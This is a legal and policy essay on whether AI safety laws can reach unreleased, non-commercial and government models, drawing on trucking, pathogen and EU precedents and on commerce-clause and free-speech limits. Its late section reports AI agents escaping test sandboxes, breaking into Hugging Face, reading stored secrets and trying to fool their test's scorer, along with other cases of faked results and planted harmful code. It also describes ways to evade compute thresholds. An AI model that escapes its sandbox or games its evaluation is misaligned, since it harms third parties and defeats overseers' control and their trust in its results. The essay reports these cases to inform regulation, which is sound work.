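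The Act distinguishes operators by whose goods they carry and on what terms. Besides common carriers, it recognises contract carriers, which haul for pay under individual agreements, and private carriers, which move their own goods, as a furniture factory does when it delivers its chairs. Common carriers needed the kind of certificate that Congress would require of airlines three years later, and contract carriers needed a permit. The commission also heard complaints about rates. It could regulate private carriers only to promote safety, by setting drivers' qualifications, maximum working hours and equipment standards. It first had to find that such rules were needed, which it did in 1940.

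Congress also exempted many operators who worked for pay from the economic rules, including taxis, school buses, hotel buses, trucks that carried only livestock or newspapers, and farmers taking their crops to market. An extra clause kept them subject to the provisions on drivers' hours and safe equipment. A farmer's truck with worn brakes is as dangerous as anyone else's, but there was no need to regulate what he charged to haul his own crops.

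Still, the safety power did not cover everyone. The 1935 definition of a private carrier required that the goods be for sale or rent, or that the trip further "any commercial enterprise", so a family moving its furniture fell outside it. The same boundary exists today. Guidance from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration describes an exemption for individuals who occasionally move personal property without pay or a business purpose, and considers how it applies to people who haul cars, boats or horses to races. The safety rules therefore apply to more than businesses that sell transport, but not to everyone whose driving could be dangerous.

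Congress can tolerate that gap because states also regulate road safety. They license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic rules against everyone, including the family with the furniture. Nobody needs the equivalent of a driving licence to run an AI model, so a federal AI law that covered only business use would leave more unregulated than the trucking rules do.

The thresholds depend on size, danger and payment. The federal rules generally cover vehicles that weigh 10,001 pounds or more. They also cover vehicles built for more than eight people if the passengers pay, or more than fifteen if they don't. A truck that carries enough hazardous material to need a warning placard is covered at any weight.

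The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) exempts transport performed by federal, state or local governments from its truck safety rules, unless a particular rule provides otherwise. The FMCSA's *Guidance for § 390.3* limits this exemption to cases where the government is itself the carrier, so a private company that does business with a government is not exempt. City employees who drive the heaviest trucks still need a commercial driver's licence.

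A 1966 law separated the economic and safety powers by transferring the safety power to the Secretary of Transportation, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Motor Carrier Safety*. The Interstate Commerce Commission kept the economic power, but Congress relaxed most economic controls in 1980 and abolished the commission at the end of 1995. The Secretary still holds the safety power, but since 1984 has had to consider costs and benefits before using it. The separation did not protect the safety rules from lobbying, and they have gained exceptions, including one on record-keeping for drivers of ready-mixed concrete who stay within 100 miles of base.

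### Pathogens: from transfer to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. He was convicted of fraud over the order, because owning the bacteria was not a crime. In response, Congress passed a law in 1996 that led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. A laboratory that already had anthrax and did not transfer it did not have to register.

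The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and exposed the weakness of that trigger. The FBI later attributed them to a scientist at an Army laboratory, who died before any trial. In the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, Congress extended registration to anyone who possesses or uses a listed pathogen or toxin, known as a "select agent". The 1996 rules had used something close to a market trigger, which applied when material changed hands, and lawmakers replaced it once they saw how much harm material could cause without being transferred. An AI law that begins at release has the same weakness.

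The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme. A laboratory must register and accept inspections, and everyone with access to the agents must pass an FBI background check. The rules apply to companies, universities and government bodies, including federal laboratories, regardless of commercial purpose or funding. They generally cover any amount of a listed living organism, but cover toxins only above a set weight, such as one milligram of botulinum toxin. Hospital laboratories that find a listed agent in a patient's sample are exempt if they report it and then transfer or destroy it within seven days.

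A list is clear, but it covers only the pathogens it names. The virus that causes Covid-19 isn't listed, although some laboratory-made hybrids of it are. The agencies must review the list at least every two years. In January 2025 they removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that pass from farm animals to people.

### Rules that follow federal money

Work with unlisted organisms falls mainly under rules tied to federal funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, first issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA in 1976, and they now cover synthetic genetic material too. An institution that takes NIH money for any such research must follow the guidelines in all of it, including privately funded projects. It must have a local biosafety committee review the riskier experiments, and it can lose its grants if it breaks the rules.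 A company that takes no federal money may follow the guidelines voluntarily.

Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have made similar rules binding on private laboratories, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made such rules binding by local ordinance in 1977, and a large biotechnology industry still grew up there. This is weak evidence against the prediction that binding rules would drive laboratories away, because Cambridge is only one city and is home to Harvard and MIT.

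A funding trigger lets an agency attach conditions to its own grants without waiting for Congress, but the rules then depend on who paid for the research, which has no bearing on how dangerous it is. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the Covid virus. NIH asked why nobody had consulted it. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its own committee and the city's health commission had approved them.

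Private work can also go unnoticed. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside, a company that sold medical test kits had an unlicensed laboratory with nearly a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious diseases. The CDC reported finding no select agents there, so the strictest federal rules didn't apply.

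The government has acknowledged that conditions on grants cannot bind people who take none. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order restricting federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Violators could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. He also directed the White House science office to write a strategy within 180 days for controlling such work where no federal money is involved, and to propose legislation if existing powers were insufficient. NIH has tightened its rules for funded research, and since June 2025 institutions have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees.

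A funding trigger would work poorly for general-purpose AI. Investors and customers pay for the leading models, so conditions on research grants would mostly bind universities that cannot afford to build such models.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Threshold | Main exemptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing | Making, possessing or using a reactor | A self-sustaining chain reaction | Defense Department reactors and most Energy Department reactors | NRC |
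| Reactor antitrust review (ended 2005 for new applications) | Applying for a commercial licence | None | Research and medical reactors | NRC, with the Attorney General's advice |
| Truck safety | Hauling for pay or for one's own business | Usually 10,001 pounds | Governments; individuals' occasional personal trips | FMCSA |
| Truck economic rules (1935) | Hauling for pay | None | Taxis, farmers, newspaper trucks and others | Interstate Commerce Commission |
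| Select agents | Possessing, using or transferring | A list of organisms; a weight for toxins | Diagnostic laboratories, briefly | CDC and Department of Agriculture |
| NIH guidelines | Taking federal money for such research | Type of experiment | Institutions without federal money | NIH, through local committees |

For reactors and trucks, as for aircraft, the safety rules cover more people than the economic rules do, and Congress later cut back the economic rules without cutting the safety rules to match. For pathogens, a rule on possession works without a comparable economic regime. Non-commercial activity often gets gentler treatment, but not under select-agent law, probably because anthrax is equally dangerous wherever it is kept.

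Existing safety rules differ in whether they cover government bodies. Federal laboratories must register their select agents, but military reactors need no NRC licence and city trucks are exempt from most federal trucking rules. Secrecy cannot fully explain the difference, since the Army's anthrax work is covered and is at least as sensitive as the work of city trucks. The select-agent rules are a precedent for covering government AI laboratories, but there are more precedents for exempting them.

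The safety triggers based on possession also all depend on a physical object that an inspector can find. A reactor is hard to hide, and even a vial of bacteria has to be stored somewhere. Model weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy in minutes. A possession rule for AI would be easiest to enforce against the few companies with very large computing centres, and much harder against someone who has downloaded a finished model.

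## How far lawmakers may reach non-commercial activity

Congress and the EU institutions have no general power to protect public safety, so any rule they make on possessing or running AI models must rest on a more specific constitutional power. Federal safety laws for private conduct in the US rest mostly on Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states, and EU product laws rest on a power to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. Both powers concern trade, but courts have read them broadly enough to support safety duties for people who sell nothing, within limits that differ between the US and the EU. American states have a general power to protect health and safety, so their rules need no link to commerce.

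### From railway couplers to home-grown marijuana

In 1893 Congress required railways to fit automatic couplers, so that workers no longer had to stand between cars to join them. The law covered only cars moving interstate traffic until 1903, when Congress extended it to every car on any railway engaged in interstate commerce. In February 1907 the Southern Railway hauled five cars with broken couplers. Three of them were carrying goods within a single state, and the company argued that Congress had no power over those three.

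In *Southern Railway Co. v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the penalties for all five cars. Justice Van Devanter wrote that Congress could protect interstate traffic "no matter what may be the source of the dangers which threaten it." He required only a "real or substantial relation" between the rule and the safety of that traffic. He found one because railways mixed local and interstate cars in the same trains, and an accident to one train endangered others. His reasoning did not depend on the railway being a business, so it would also justify the aviation statute's coverage of a private flight that might endanger an airliner.

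The Court extended the power to people growing crops for themselves in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). To keep wheat prices up, a 1938 law limited how much each farm could grow. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer with an allotment of 11.1 acres, sowed 23 and said the extra wheat was for his own farm. The Court upheld his penalty. It reasoned that a farmer who feeds his own wheat to his chickens doesn't need to buy any, and that all such farmers together affect the national price, even though one farmer makes no difference.

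*United States v. Lopez* (1995) was the first case in almost sixty years in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law for exceeding the commerce power. Lopez, a student, had taken a handgun to school, which a 1990 law made a federal crime. The government argued that guns in schools led to violence and worse education, and that both damaged the national economy. The Court replied that this reasoning would let Congress regulate anything. It also found that carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity, and that the law did not require prosecutors to link the particular gun to interstate commerce. Congress then rewrote the law to cover only guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, and appeals courts have upheld that version. The Court struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), even though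 Congress had gathered extensive evidence of the economic harm.

Two California patients relied on these decisions to challenge the federal ban on marijuana, which they used as medicine and had not bought. They lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Justice Stevens's majority opinion compared their marijuana to Filburn's wheat and held that judges need only find a "rational basis" for thinking that such activity, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce. It distinguished *Lopez* because the drug laws regulate the production, distribution and consumption of a commodity with a lucrative national market, which it called "quintessentially economic" activities. Justice Scalia, concurring, thought Congress could regulate even non-economic local activity when this is necessary to a wider regulation of interstate commerce. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing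 that the power covered only buying and selling across state lines.

### A university and an unreleased model

Suppose Congress required anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold to test it for dangerous abilities and to guard the weights. A company that trains such a model and keeps it in-house would have a weak constitutional defence. It buys chips from other states, pays engineers, raises money from investors and often uses the model to build things it will sell. This work is economic activity in the sense that mattered in *Lopez*, even though no customer has used the model. Congress's power over commerce therefore reaches well beyond the commercial supply that triggers most product laws, and the Constitution does not require Congress to leave unreleased models out of an AI law.

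A university is a harder case, because its researchers may train a model only to study it. *Wickard* and *Raich* would still help the government, since AI models have a large national market and a university that trains its own has less need to buy access to someone else's. This argument works best if the law also covers companies. The patients in *Raich* lost because their marijuana was a small part of a market that Congress was regulating as a whole. A safety statute that applied only to people outside the market would look more like the gun law in *Lopez*. So Congress could regulate prices and competition in a separate statute, as it did for aviation, but it would be wise to cover commercial and non-commercial developers in the same safety statute.

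*Southern Railway* supports the same rule without relying on a market in AI. If a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids, banks or railways, anyone who runs it can endanger interstate commerce, whatever their motive. Congress could copy the aviation definition and cover any model that may endanger interstate networks. The argument's weak point is evidence, because the danger from a new model is partly a forecast, whereas in 1911 it was well known that railways coupled local and interstate cars together. Congress could make findings about the danger, but *Morrison* showed that such findings are not always enough. The argument is also weaker for harms such as one person using a model to poison another, because linking that harm to interstate commerce depends mainly on the kind of reasoning that the Court rejected in *Lopez*.

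Congress could instead require a link to interstate commerce in each case, as it did when it rewrote the school gun law. Most advanced AI chips cross a state line or a national border before anyone uses them, and hobbyists download model weights over an interstate network. Courts have long accepted a similar link in the federal ban on gun possession by felons, where it is enough that the gun once crossed a state line.

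### Judges who want a narrower power

Some federal judges now want to abandon that precedent. In a concurrence printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Felon Gun Possession Bans, the Commerce Clause, and the Second Amendment* (2026), Judge Don Willett doubted that mere gun possession fits any category of activity that Congress may regulate as commerce. In July 2026 his court, the full Fifth Circuit, agreed to rehear the case of Curtis Squire, who had earlier felony convictions and kept a handgun in his New Orleans home. According to the Washington Examiner's *A gun sat in a living room*, Squire's lawyers then dropped their Second Amendment argument and contended that Congress has no power to ban simple possession.

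The Fifth Circuit is closely divided on how much to reopen. In *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (November 2026), its judges voted nine to eight against sending a Commerce Clause challenge to the federal machine-gun ban straight to the full court. Judge Andrew Oldham pointed out in dissent that the ban does not even require a link to interstate commerce in each case. He also cited a 2026 opinion in which Justice Thomas argued that the link in the felon law is irrelevant.

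The Supreme Court has been more cautious. In December 2025 it declined to hear a challenge from Canna Provisions (2025) and other Massachusetts cannabis growers, who had asked it to overrule the rational-basis holding in *Raich* (JURIST, *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws*, 2025).

The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to review an 1868 ban on distilling spirits at home, which applies even to people who drink everything they make. A trial judge had ruled that neither the taxing power nor the commerce power supports the ban. On appeal the government dropped the commerce argument, according to Reason's *A Circuit Split Gives SCOTUS an Opportunity To Overturn a Federal Law* (2026). In its petition, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) asks only whether the ban is necessary and proper for collecting taxes. John Ream, an Ohio brewpub owner who wants to distil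 whisky at home, asked the justices to consider the commerce power as well, and the government urged them not to, according to the Associated Press story *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*. The decision may therefore leave *Raich* unchanged, though it will show how the justices view federal bans on hobbies.

If the Court narrowed *Raich*, Congress could probably still regulate AI companies, because their in-house work is economic on almost any view except Thomas's. Hobbyists would be the most likely to fall outside Congress's power, followed by universities. Federal law could then cover hobbyists only through an act that crosses state lines, such as posting a modified model online.

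### The EU's internal-market power

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, harmonise national laws to establish the internal market and make it work. The AI Act is based mainly on this article. A law based on the article may promote safety, but it must also genuinely improve the market.

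The main limit on the article comes from a dispute over tobacco. In 1998 the EU used the article's predecessor to ban nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. Germany sued, arguing that the ban's real purpose was public health, on which the treaty does not let the EU harmonise national law. Britain defended the ban as a measure to remove obstacles to trade. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the ban in *Federal Republic of Germany v European Parliament and Council* (2000).

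The judges held that the EU has no general power to regulate the market. A harmonising law must remove likely obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and banning tobacco advertising on café ashtrays and parasols did not help anyone trade in those items. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Annulment of the Tobacco Advertising Directive* adds that the judges would have accepted a partial ban, for example in magazines and newspapers. Such publications cross borders, and different national rules could hold them up. The EU later passed a narrower ban, which the judges upheld in 2006. They accepted that health can be the decisive reason for what a law requires, as long as the law really improves the market.

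A rule on AI development could pass this test if national rules were diverging. If one country licensed large training runs and its neighbour did not, companies would have a reason to move their training, and the EU could legislate to remove the distortion. It would be harder to argue that a student's experiment distorts competition.

### Two laws for one technology

The EU has two laws on modified microbes and two on dangerous chemicals, in each case one under its environmental power and one under its internal-market power. The treaties have changed since some of these laws passed, so the article numbers below are the current ones.

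| Law | Legal basis | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2009/41/EC | Environment (Article 192) | Contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms |
| Directive 2001/18/EC | Internal market (Article 114) | Field trials and sale of genetically modified organisms |
| Seveso III Directive, 2012/18/EU | Environment (Article 192) | Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances |
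| REACH Regulation, 1907/2006 | Internal market (Article 114) | Making, importing, selling and using chemicals |

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) applies to any person or organisation responsible for work with modified microbes in a contained facility, whether or not they sell anything. They must assess the risks, place the work in one of four classes and notify the authorities before first using a site. Work in the two most dangerous classes needs consent in advance. Lawmakers' stated reason for acting at EU level was that escaped microbes can reproduce and spread into other countries. The directive stops applying once someone has lawfully placed the organism on the market, provided the user follows any conditions of that approval.

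Seveso III, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant accident released dioxin in 1976, likewise applies according to how dangerous a site is. A site that holds 10 tonnes of chlorine must take basic precautions, and one that holds 25 tonnes must also give the authorities a detailed safety report. These rules apply whether or not the operator sells chlorine, though military sites are exempt.

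The internal-market laws also cover some non-commercial activity, despite their legal basis. The 2001 directive regulates both sales and releases for any other purpose, so a university needs consent for a field trial of a genetically modified crop that it will never market. Under REACH, a company that makes a tonne or more of a chemical in a year generally has to register it, even if it uses all of it in its own factory. REACH has exemptions for scientific research on small quantities. These laws suggest that Article 114 can support duties on activity that involves no sale, at least inside a law that also regulates sales.

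The environmental article would be less useful for AI than it has been for microbes and chemicals. It covers human health as well as nature, so it might support a rule on models that help to design organisms, but it seems unlikely to justify a rule on models that hack into banks. Judgments excerpted in Tobacco Control Laws' *Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament* also require lawmakers to choose a legal basis using objective factors, chiefly the law's aim and content, rather than the label they give it. Article 352 of the treaty can fill gaps in the EU's powers, but only if every member state agrees.

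An AI counterpart to the EU's contained-use directive would therefore probably have to rest on Article 114 as well, and lawmakers would need evidence that national rules on training were diverging or likely to diverge. That seems possible for companies' in-house work, so the AI Act's exemption for research before release looks more like a policy choice than a treaty limit. The law would still exclude many government laboratories, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

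### Code and weights as speech

Even where lawmakers have the power to regulate an activity, people's rights limit how they can use it. In the United States, one objection to rules on open-weight models is that publishing such models is speech protected by the First Amendment.

The argument over whether code is protected speech began in the 1990s, when the federal government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, each sued. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein, finding that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas and test each other's work. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it is not binding. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and held that the First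 Amendment protects source code generally, because programmers exchange ideas in it much as musicians do in scores. It left open whether the export rules were valid.

A researcher who posts model weights could argue that they too convey ideas, since other researchers study them, reproduce results with them and publish what they find. Counterarguments mostly concern what weights do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate through code but upheld the law that barred distributing software that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law targeted what the code made a computer do.

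The Third Circuit has since narrowed the claim, holding in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code" at all. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working pistol, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. Judge Krause borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank teaches people how to rob banks, but nobody has a right to do it. She rejected the comparison between code and a musical score, since a score can't carry out a task just because someone has written it.

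Courts in that circuit must now decide whether a piece of code is covered by considering its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a comment on the case in a Richmond law journal, calls this a new five-factor test. The court ruled against the company without fully applying the test, because the company's complaint hadn't explained what the files did or expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that technology companies had still gained something, since the court agreed that code can be protected.

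Several of these factors would weigh against protecting model weights. No programmer writes them line by line, people can't read ideas in them directly, and most people who download them want to run the model. A laboratory that releases weights so that others can check a published finding has a stronger claim to protection. A paper about the model's design would remain fully protected under these factors.

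Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, the courts in *Junger* and *Corley* called only for intermediate scrutiny of rules on computer code. Under that test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing every model trained with more than a set amount of compute would cover harmless models too, so it would be harder to defend than a ban limited to models that testing has shown to have dangerous abilities.

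The Supreme Court may soon consider these issues. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the justices to decide when the First Amendment covers code, arguing that appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, and the justices have not yet acted on the petition (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

The speech objection mainly protects people who publish models. It is much weaker against a rule that requires a company to test a model it runs in-house or to protect the weights from theft, because neither duty stops anyone from publishing.

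### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This is close to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The definition covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the Act protects a hobbyist's graphics card as well as a company's data centre. Legislators derived the right from the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression.

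Under this test, Montana would have more trouble defending a hazard trigger than many consumer rules. The Act's list of compelling interests includes stopping fraud, protecting people from knowingly distributed deepfakes and abating nuisances from data centres, but not preventing large-scale attacks with AI. The list is open-ended, though, and the preamble acknowledges warnings from industry leaders that some uses of powerful computing may endanger public health and safety. A state lawyer could reasonably argue that preventing mass casualties is at least as compelling as preventing data-centre noise, but it would be harder to prove that no less restrictive rule would work.

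The Act imposes one safety duty. Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but not until the system is in use. Legislators adopted this policy requirement in place of the shutdown capabilities that an earlier title of the bill called for.

The Montana Act may have little practical effect on AI law. It does not bind Congress, and a later Montana legislature could amend it. It also protects use for "lawful purposes" without defining them, so if Montana made it a crime to train a large model without safety tests, the state could argue that such training was no longer lawful. Accepting that argument would leave the Act with almost nothing to protect, so a court would probably reject it and require the state to show that the testing rule was necessary.

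## General-purpose models as hazards

Safety rules that apply to AI models whether or not they are sold make sense only if an unsold model can harm outsiders. Until 2026, the evidence that one could was mostly forecasts. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking.

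### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full abilities, the company had switched off safeguards that its public products have. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the open internet.

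The sandboxes had been leaking for weeks before the break-in. These are the main dates, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents' activity brings down an internal software service, which OpenAI then repairs |
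| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents get out to the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

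The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single machine to control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored material in someone's account on another service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

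The lasting damage seems to have been small. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without permission, 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it and pass. Somebody with the same access and worse aims could have tampered with software that many other companies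 download.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed any OpenAI data. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

Two models took part in the Hugging Face breach. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, running with fewer safeguards than customers get. The other did most of the work, and OpenAI (2026) described it as "an internal-only research prototype" that "was never intended for public release." A small number of employees had used it for research. Laws that apply only once a model is supplied can miss a model like this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents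 may not apply to it.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic found four occasions on which its Claude models, one of them an internal research model, entered real third-party systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors that had left models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped on their own. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

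### Other routes to harm without a sale

A model's weights are worth stealing from the day training ends, whether or not the developer plans to sell access. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot cut the thief off. Public evidence of such thefts is thin. Kutuzov's *Particularly dangerous* mentions a Bloomberg source who said that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Unauthorised use is less serious than theft of the weights, but it suggests that access controls can fail. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic has delayed training a recent model to strengthen its security.

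Insiders can misuse a model without stealing it. Researchers who test models often work with versions that lack the public guardrails, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how a malicious employee could use one to organise a cyberattack. Contractors can have such access too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors used Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that stop the models from helping to build biological weapons. A missing filter does not injure anyone by itself, but it left a large group of contractors outside a protection that Anthropic had judged necessary for its customers.

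Developers also use their models to build the next ones. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code going into Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A model with the wrong aims could hide an unfavorable test result or weaken a safeguard in its successor, and customers might receive the flaw years later without having used the model that caused it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues on these grounds that internal use is "upstream" of public release. This route is the most speculative, but something like a small version of it happened during the July incident, when a different unreleased OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

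A company, university or volunteer group that publishes a model's weights can spread a dangerous ability without selling anything, and it cannot take the copies back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that this makes open-weight models harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic competes with open models, and critics such as Trump administration adviser David Sacks have said such warnings could lead to rules that entrench the largest developers.

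The strongest open-weight models now come from companies, so a non-commercial group is more likely to modify one than to build its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them only six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability as of October 2026. Epoch AI also found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about 1,000 dollars per attack.

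Government bodies run powerful models too, usually without customers. The closest public example comes from testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates companies' models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the Institute documented 19 actions during its cyber tests that it had not authorized. Models tried to invent online personas and to slip harmful code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. A market rule might cover Anthropic for supplying its model, but the danger to outsiders arose while a government was running the models. Much less is public about models that governments train for themselves.

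### How far internal models run ahead

A market trigger misses the period between finishing a model and releasing it, which varies a lot. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Models like the one that broke into Hugging Face are never released, so a market trigger never covers them.

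The gap in ability is harder to measure than the gap in time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR found none that was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. However, some publicly documented models, such as Mythos Preview, were not available to the public.

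By August, Anthropic staff were heavily using an internal system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 showed a "noticeable improvement" over Mythos 5 on many internal tasks, though the gain was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

The gap seems to have widened since then. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models significantly more capable than public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the companies (summarised in NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*). Business Today reported that by then an unreleased version of Claude had helped a mathematician find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an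 unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

Some researchers expect companies to continue holding models back. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interview participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, while a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also saw commercial pressure to release models, since a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly.

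### Counting training operations

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to identify which models are dangerous enough to regulate as hazards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons for using it: compute is easy to measure, it correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type, and small developers are automatically exempt because they can't afford large training runs. Compute is also the only measure available before the model exists, so a regulator can require good security from the first day of training.

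If a company has 100,000 chips and each performs an effective 10^15 operations a second (the speed it sustains in practice, not its advertised maximum), together they perform 10^20 operations a second. They would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Developers can get a strong model without reaching the threshold. In distillation, they train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, and the smaller one keeps much of the stronger one's ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating a model's abilities from the original training run. If the smaller model takes 10^24 operations, the same 100,000 chips can train it in less than three hours. Developers can also stay below the threshold by fine-tuning published weights, since this adds so little compute.

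Developers can also use more compute when running the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations needs about 10^11 to run. A developer might use 10^14 instead, a thousand times as much, and none of it would count as training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and that none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

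OpenAI described its research prototype in the July incident as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so training compute alone would probably have put the two in the same class. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main drivers of the incident were agents that used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". Some had reasoning budgets far larger than any OpenAI offers to customers.

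*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests a lower US threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for expanded models, which developers make by enlarging an existing model instead of starting again. Expansion saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. The lower threshold is right for a developer who saves half, but one who saves 76 percent could match a 10^26 model with only 2.4 × 10^25 operations and stay under the threshold.

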